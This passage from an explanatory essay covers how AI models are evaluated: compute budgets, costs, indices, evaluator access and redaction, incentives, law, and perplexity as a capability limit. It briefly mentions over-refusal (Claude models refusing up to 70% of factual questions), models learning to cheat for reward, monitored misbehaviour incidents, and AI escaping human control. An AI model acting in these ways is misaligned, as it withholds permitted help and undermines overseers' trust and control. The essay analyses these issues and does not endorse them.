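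The scoring rule was also generous. Models could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any of them was correct. In half of the runs, models received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Customers usually have no answer key, so the lower figure is more relevant to ordinary use. Even that may be too high, since they have to choose one answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

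A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, and millions for work that takes an hour. Models completed a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours only when they had at least 30 million tokens. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% time horizon of the leading models was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. Over the past year, the horizon grew about 60% faster with the larger limit, because newer models make better use of extra computing. A low limit can therefore understate both what models can do and how quickly they are improving.

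McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against computing budget instead of a single score. They also calculate whether the curve is still rising at the highest budget tested, *L*:

$$g = \frac{y(L) - y(L/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where *y* is the score in percentage points. If doubling the budget raises a score from 60% to 62%, *g* is about 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing. They treat anything below 1 point as a sign that the curve is levelling off. If it is still rising, the reported score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

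The relevant part of the curve depends on the decision. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities needs the high-budget end, because a well-funded attacker could pay for it. A shop needs the score at the budget it would set, since it wouldn't use 50 million tokens to handle a £20 refund.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adds that a report should explain how the model's attempts ended and how the evaluator combined several answers into one result.

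### Cost

Few evaluation reports include the cost of running the models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who found almost no disclosure of this cost in well-known agent benchmark papers. The omission matters because one system can cost nine times as much as another and produce nearly the same results.

Suppose one refund agent costs 10p per request and fails on 10% of requests, while another costs 90p and fails on 8%. The second costs an extra 80p per request to avoid failures on 2% of requests, or £40 per failure avoided. That is worth paying if the typical failure sends £90 to a stranger, but not if staff can correct a failure for £5.

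### One index or several scores

Composite indices reduce many results to one number. The testing company Artificial Analysis has built its index as a weighted average of scores on selected tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark along with the ability of each model, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

A single combined score helps track progress over years, because new tests can replace saturated ones without breaking the series. It also reduces the effect of luck on any one test and makes it harder for a company to quote only the benchmark it won, which is easy with a long list of separate scores. If two equally good models take 20 unrelated tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

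The main objection to an index is that its weights reflect someone else's priorities. Suppose one model scores 90 on coding and 60 on customer service, and another scores 70 and 76. With equal weights the first model wins 75 to 73, but if customer service counts for 60%, the second wins 73.6 to 72.

NIST's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro gives both kinds of result.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
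|---|---|---|
| Combined rating | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (natural sciences) | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% |

The combined rating puts Opus well ahead. A software team would probably agree with that ranking, but someone who needed help with mathematics would have no reason to.

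A widely watched index also becomes a target. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

An index is better for charting the field's progress, but someone deciding whether to use a particular system needs separate measures. Safety results in particular should not be included in any average. CAISI, the centre at NIST that tests advanced models, uses both approaches in its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The report covers the model's capabilities, its security as an agent and its safeguards in separate sections, and an appendix gives the statistics behind a combined rating.

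### A profile of the refund agent

The shop could fit its results on one page. The figures below are invented, but the pass marks are those in the agent's specification.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Written refund requests of up to £100 from UK customers |
| System tested | A named model version with the shop's instructions and tools, in a copy of its order system |
| Ordinary cases settled correctly | 291 of 300 (97%, 95% interval 94.4% to 98.4%); pass mark 95% |
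| Comparison with staff on the same cases | Staff settled 288 correctly; agent ahead by 1 point (±2.5) |
| Serious errors in ordinary cases | 0 of 300 (upper limit 1%); pass mark 0 |
| Serious errors in rare cases | 0 of 60 (upper limit 5%); pass mark 0 |
| Needless transfers to staff | 18 of 300 (6%, 3.8% to 9.3%); pass mark 10% |
| Correct in all of five runs | 91 of 100 cases (84% to 95%) |
| Budget and cost | One attempt, at most 200,000 tokens; 8p and 40 seconds on average |
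| First month of use | Staff corrected 11 of 400 refunds (2.8%, 1.5% to 4.9%) |
| Not tested | Phone calls, larger refunds, fraudsters who learn from repeated attempts |
| Repeat the test after | Any change to the model, instructions, tools or refund policy |

The agent passes, but some of the evidence is thin. The interval for ordinary cases extends slightly below 95%, so the shop should have decided in advance whether the score itself or the bottom of its interval had to reach the pass mark. The upper limit on the rate of serious errors in rare cases is still 5%, so adding more rare cases would improve the test most. These results would justify a limited release in which staff check payments afterwards, but not full automation.

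### NIST's draft practices

Profiles are easier to compare if evaluators agree on what to record. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, use or test AI models, and took comments until March 31.

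NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. International guidance published in July cites the draft, and NIST's list of the centre's updates in early December includes no final version. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a separate draft about measuring uplift for comment until February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

Researchers at Princeton University asked for repeated runs to be a basic requirement and for reports to include the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity. They urged NIST to treat releasing transcripts as necessary for judging safety, since final scores alone would not have shown that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench. They also warned that a wrong answer key distorts measures of an agent's confidence more than measures of its accuracy. An agent that is confident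 and right looks overconfident if the key has the wrong answer.

*Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups, calls for tests of discrimination in high-stakes uses such as housing and lending, with separate results for legally protected groups and monitoring after release. When NFHA tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race, its staff had to read the raw data to find invented information and faulty prompts that the automated scoring had missed. NFHA also found that evaluators cannot repeat their test if a company withdraws the AI model they used as a grader.

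Separate results for each group need much larger samples. If the shop divided 300 cases equally among six groups, each would have 50, and a score of 80% for one group would have a margin of error of ±11 points.

### Guidance from the international network

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union agreed on further guidance in July 2026. This guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. It recommends running each item several times, comparing AI graders with human judgement on a sample, keeping full logs and reporting uncertainty. It also recommends recording which company served the model, because providers can run the same model with different settings and get different results.

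The most detailed advice is about tuning a model's instructions and settings to get its best performance. Evaluators should tune on one part of the test and report the score on another, since otherwise they may choose settings that only happen to suit the questions they tuned on. The network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score.

With 200 items, only 40 to 60 would remain for the final score, and a result of 80% would have a margin of ±10 to 12 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more. An evaluator with a small test should therefore tune less or find more items.

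The guidance leaves out most of what the refund shop needs. It does not cover agent evaluations, red-teaming, human uplift studies, tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, building a new test or interpreting the results. The network says many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says its next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

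AISI also describes related work by the network's members. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards.

### A shared format for results

Even evaluators who follow the same practices may publish results in incompatible formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a public database for evaluation results. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used, how they accessed it, what settings they chose and how to interpret the score. Evaluators can also attach the model's answer to each question. Software converts results from three widely used evaluation harnesses to this format and checks new records for missing fields and formatting errors.

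By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors had converted these results from 31 formats. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* later put the total at about 230,000 and estimated that reproducing the results would cost up to $370,000, not counting expensive work such as agent tests and repeated runs.

The database keeps conflicting results side by side so that users can look for the cause. For example, evaluators reported MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different harnesses. Batzner and colleagues also repeated official tests of three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results question by question. In one case, the official answers were blank and scored zero, while the repeated run produced real answers. In another, the two runs used different examples, so their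 scores weren't comparable.

The format can't recover information that nobody recorded, and about 98% of the results don't identify the service or software that ran the model. Batzner and colleagues accepted incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. That makes the database more useful for finding gaps and contradictions than for ranking models. Its support is weakest for multi-agent systems, human votes and tests that combine text with images or sound.

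## Cost, access and incentives at the AI companies

Recording a result in a shared format takes little work or money, but producing a good result can take weeks of expert work, expensive agent runs and access to a company's internal data. The company may then prefer not to publish the result.

### What better tests cost

A test with a human baseline has two main costs, people's time and the agents' attempts:

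$$C = n\,(h\,t\,w + m\,k\,c)$$

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *h* is the number of people who attempt each task, *t* is the number of hours each person spends on a task and *w* is their hourly pay. For the agents, *m* is the number of models, *k* is the number of attempts each model makes at each task and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose a test has 30 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. Four people attempt each task for $100 an hour, and each model attempts each task six times at $100 per attempt. The human baseline costs $192,000, and each model adds $18,000.

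Evaluators therefore save most by cutting back on human baselines. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but *Time Horizon 1.1* reports measured human times for only five of them, and METR estimated the rest. The previous version had 14 such tasks, six of which had measured times. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already describes the larger suite as nearly saturated.

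Time horizons are growing about tenfold per year. If tasks had to lengthen at the same rate, the 16-hour tasks in the example would become 160-hour tasks within a year. The baseline would cost $1.92 million, and each task would take a participant four weeks of full-time work.

Agent runs used to be cheaper. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's best standard run on ARC-AGI-3 alone cost $26,000. Measuring reliability multiplies the cost because each task needs several runs. Expert grading can cost even more. Grading one model on GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours, which would cost about $200,000 at $100 an hour.

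Evaluators also can't always rerun old models on a revised test. When METR updated its suite, it remeasured only 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some were too weak to affect the trend. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, so one model's old figure isn't directly comparable with another model's new one.

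METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. Sums like these help explain why academics, small evaluators and ordinary businesses rely on existing benchmarks, but they are a poor explanation for why the leading AI companies do, since those companies spend billions of dollars on computing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, which is little more than half a year of one person's work. Permission to see the data was much harder to get than the money.

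### What evaluators can see and publish

METR worked under three sets of terms in 2026. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then assessed one of Anthropic's internal documents. In November, METR published a much deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

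| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, October | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR examined | The model, its unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | One internal risk report | Data on unreleased models and training, plus about 15 staff interviews |
| The company's power over publication | Had to approve the post, and could block conclusions based on non-public information | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
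| What the company did | Approved it without changing the conclusions | Redacted nothing | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the June post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it supports such checks because they let companies share technical details with outsiders. But the understanding gave METR no right to a limited review, and METR warned that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

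The November terms were better in one important respect, because METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR could also freely share its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers progress faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could be useful to malicious actors.

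Both reasons are plausible. If details of a training method leaked, a rival could use them the same day. Hackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Readers can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing result, so they have to trust METR, which saw the material.

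The amount of redaction is a poor measure of a company's openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but METR had seen only one report. The November assessment was much more heavily redacted because METR had seen far more material. Redaction also depends on the subject. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. How fast a company is improving its models is more commercially sensitive than the risk from its internal agents.

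Even partial access changed what the public learned. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report made this claim with less certainty, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

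METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic more directly, finding that its February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. Companies with power over publication therefore do not always use it to suppress criticism. But the published reviews are weak evidence that they never would, because a vetoed review would not be published.

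Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that auditors usually check a claim against an agreed standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Researchers can develop such methods only if they can examine and dispute the evidence. Expert judgement based on secret data can help with an urgent decision, but other researchers can't build on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

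### Why companies hesitate to publish failures

In launch announcements, AI companies favour whatever produces a high score and have little reason to report a lower one beside it. OpenAI quoted the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results and gave partial scores for Agents' Last Exam, though none of these figures was false.

A company that reports its product's failures is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't report theirs. Suppose two companies sell AI agents that handle refunds, and each agent makes one serious error per 1,000 requests. If only one company publishes its error rate, buyers see a known fault in its product and none in its competitor's, so it loses sales even though the products are equally safe. If both published, neither would be at a disadvantage, but each has a reason to wait for the other to go first.

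AI companies might publish their error rates voluntarily, but only if buyers know that a company has the result and can compare it with others. Economists argue that the company with the fewest errors gains by publishing. Buyers then assume that the companies that haven't published are worse, so the second-best publishes too, and so on until only the worst hasn't. But most published AI results lack at least one setting needed to repeat the test, so a company with a bad record can plausibly blame the difference on the test.

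Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that recruits often choose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals become interested in the practice when they hear this. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is believable for practices that recruits can see, such as letting evaluators into the building, but it is less likely to work for error rates that nobody can compare. The evidence for it is Amodei's own experience, and he has a stake in the argument.

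An AI company may fund a test that is used to evaluate its own models. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, and its agreement with Epoch AI prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have been more open. Epoch kept some problems hidden from OpenAI, which lets outsiders check one way this conflict of interest could affect the scores but does not remove the conflict.

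An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on AI companies for access. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Of the 15 model evaluations it lists, it did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. An evaluator that offends a company with closed models could lose the ability to test them before release, which may matter more to it than a fee.

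### The case for testing in-house

Companies have good reasons to do most of the testing themselves. Their staff can test a model while it is still in training, see its internal records and fix what they find. They can also use data that privacy rules keep from outsiders, such as the real ChatGPT conversations and past tool responses that OpenAI needed to build its simulations of deployment. Internal tests can also affect release decisions, as when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

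The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a division of labour in which internal teams assess a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, and outsiders confirm or add to their findings. METR's June evaluation supports part of this approach. OpenAI's own monitoring had found incidents of misbehaviour, which OpenAI shared with METR, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI could also catch worse problems.

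Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objects in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". This can bias the results, and it discourages companies from sharing information. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, calls in-house evaluation a "competitive differentiator". A company that sees its tests this way has a reason to keep them private.

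Outside evaluators can check a company's results without repeating every test. If a company reports 200 successes and ten of them are wrong, an evaluator who examines 60 at random will find at least one of the ten about 97% of the time. For this to work, the company must not know in advance which results the evaluator will choose, and it must hand over the full records. The check is cheap, but it can't reveal a test that the company never ran or a task it left out.

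Brundage (2026) finds that outside checks on AI are less rigorous than those on consumer goods, company accounts and food supply chains.

### Agreements between evaluators and between rivals

Evaluators could refuse to work on poor terms. METR helped to launch the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators whose first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A shared standard prevents a company from getting weaker terms by turning to another member, but the company can still hire an evaluator outside the forum or do without one. METR's June agreement, signed months after the forum began, gave OpenAI the legal right to block some conclusions. The November terms were better, but there is no evidence that the forum was the reason.

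Companies can also test each other's models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the findings. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

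The pilot worked in the sense that each company published weaknesses in the other's models that its rival might not have disclosed. Rivals have the expertise for this work and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to choose tests that suit their own models, or to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Either company can withdraw whenever the results become too damaging, so such exchanges can supplement an independent evaluator but not replace one.

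### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund, starting with money from the Frontier Model Forum. Philanthropy has paid for much independent testing so far, but it is unpredictable and too small. A common fund would weaken the financial tie between an evaluator and the company it is testing. The industry would still control the fund's size and could shrink it after a series of unwelcome findings.

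Pollution audits in India provide the best evidence that it matters how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less.

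The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much a central fund would achieve alone. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI model. But the experiment suggests that choosing the auditor independently and checking the auditor's work are as important as the source of the money.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would leave evaluators open to influence from the AI companies they evaluate. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the US Commerce Department and report any imminent serious risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract after a harsh report. Having the department assign evaluators to companies would remove much of that pressure.

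### Legal duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence, and that companies usually choose their benchmarks internally. A company could therefore meet the requirement with tests that its model is likely to pass.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, goes further and calls for qualified independent evaluators in addition to companies' own testing. Exceptions include models no riskier than one already assessed and companies that look early for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. Companies should also give evaluators appropriate access, but the code doesn't define what that is, so arrangements as different as METR's in June and November could both qualify. The code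 has made outside testing a normal expectation, but while companies choose the tests, it is much harder to tell whether the code has improved them.

California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. It requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators contributed to assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will influence AI governance well beyond the state.

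Amodei's November 2026 proposals would make more of this compulsory across the United States. They include risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. Under them, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted the proposal for embedded evaluators, and METR's November assessment is the first substantial test of it. The assessment showed that the arrangement can work, but also that giving evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

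Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. The concern is reasonable because much of the cost of testing is fixed. A $5 million evaluation is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could stop a small one from releasing a model. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei's role but draws a different conclusion. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, and objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules.

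The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the details, but it does little to undermine the case for outside testing. Congress could apply the rules only to the most capable models, pay for small companies' evaluations, or write rules that the industry dislikes. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic's earlier draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and could even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company can therefore capture a law by weakening it, as well as by making it expensive for other companies to follow.

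None of Amodei's November proposals is law. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they were received coolly outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled but may have better prospects when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

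### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Laws and agreements that limit AI models' capabilities need a way to measure those capabilities. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

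Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\ln p_1 + \ln p_2 + \dots + \ln p_N}{N}\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity needs no graders or human baselines, it costs little to calculate, and evaluators can measure it on newly written text that no model has seen. It also improves gradually, so it doesn't saturate as suddenly as an exam.

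Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

Two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. Better tools and larger computing budgets also let an agent do more without changing the model's perplexity.

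A limit is easy to game because companies would want their models to look less capable, whereas on a leaderboard they want them to look as capable as possible. Suppose a developer adjusts the model in the example so that it gives the correct token a probability of 40% instead of 50%. Its perplexity rises from 2 to 2.5, but if the correct token is still the most likely one, the model can write exactly the same answers as before. An evaluator could prevent this particular trick by testing the model before the adjustment, but would need access to that version.

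Kaplan's third objection follows from the first two. If a law limits one route to greater capability, companies will invest in others. Reinforcement learning may be a less safe route, because a model rewarded for results can learn to cheat to get the reward.

Many ordinary evaluation practices would also have to change under a capability limit. For example, counting cheating as failure would help a company whose model cheated often, because the model would look less capable. A regulator enforcing the limit would need the highest credible estimate of the model's capability instead of an estimate of its performance in ordinary use.

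A legal limit on the speed of AI progress would face a similar problem. METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the limit were twice the earlier rate, Anthropic's compliance would depend on the method used, so the company would have an incentive to argue for methods that gave lower figures.

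Perplexity could still be one warning sign among several, since a sudden improvement would be worth investigating even if perplexity is a poor measure of danger. A regulator would also need tests of what the finished system can do, and an evaluator with the right to run them. OpenAI and Anthropic would both be subject to the limit, so neither should have the final say on how to measure it.
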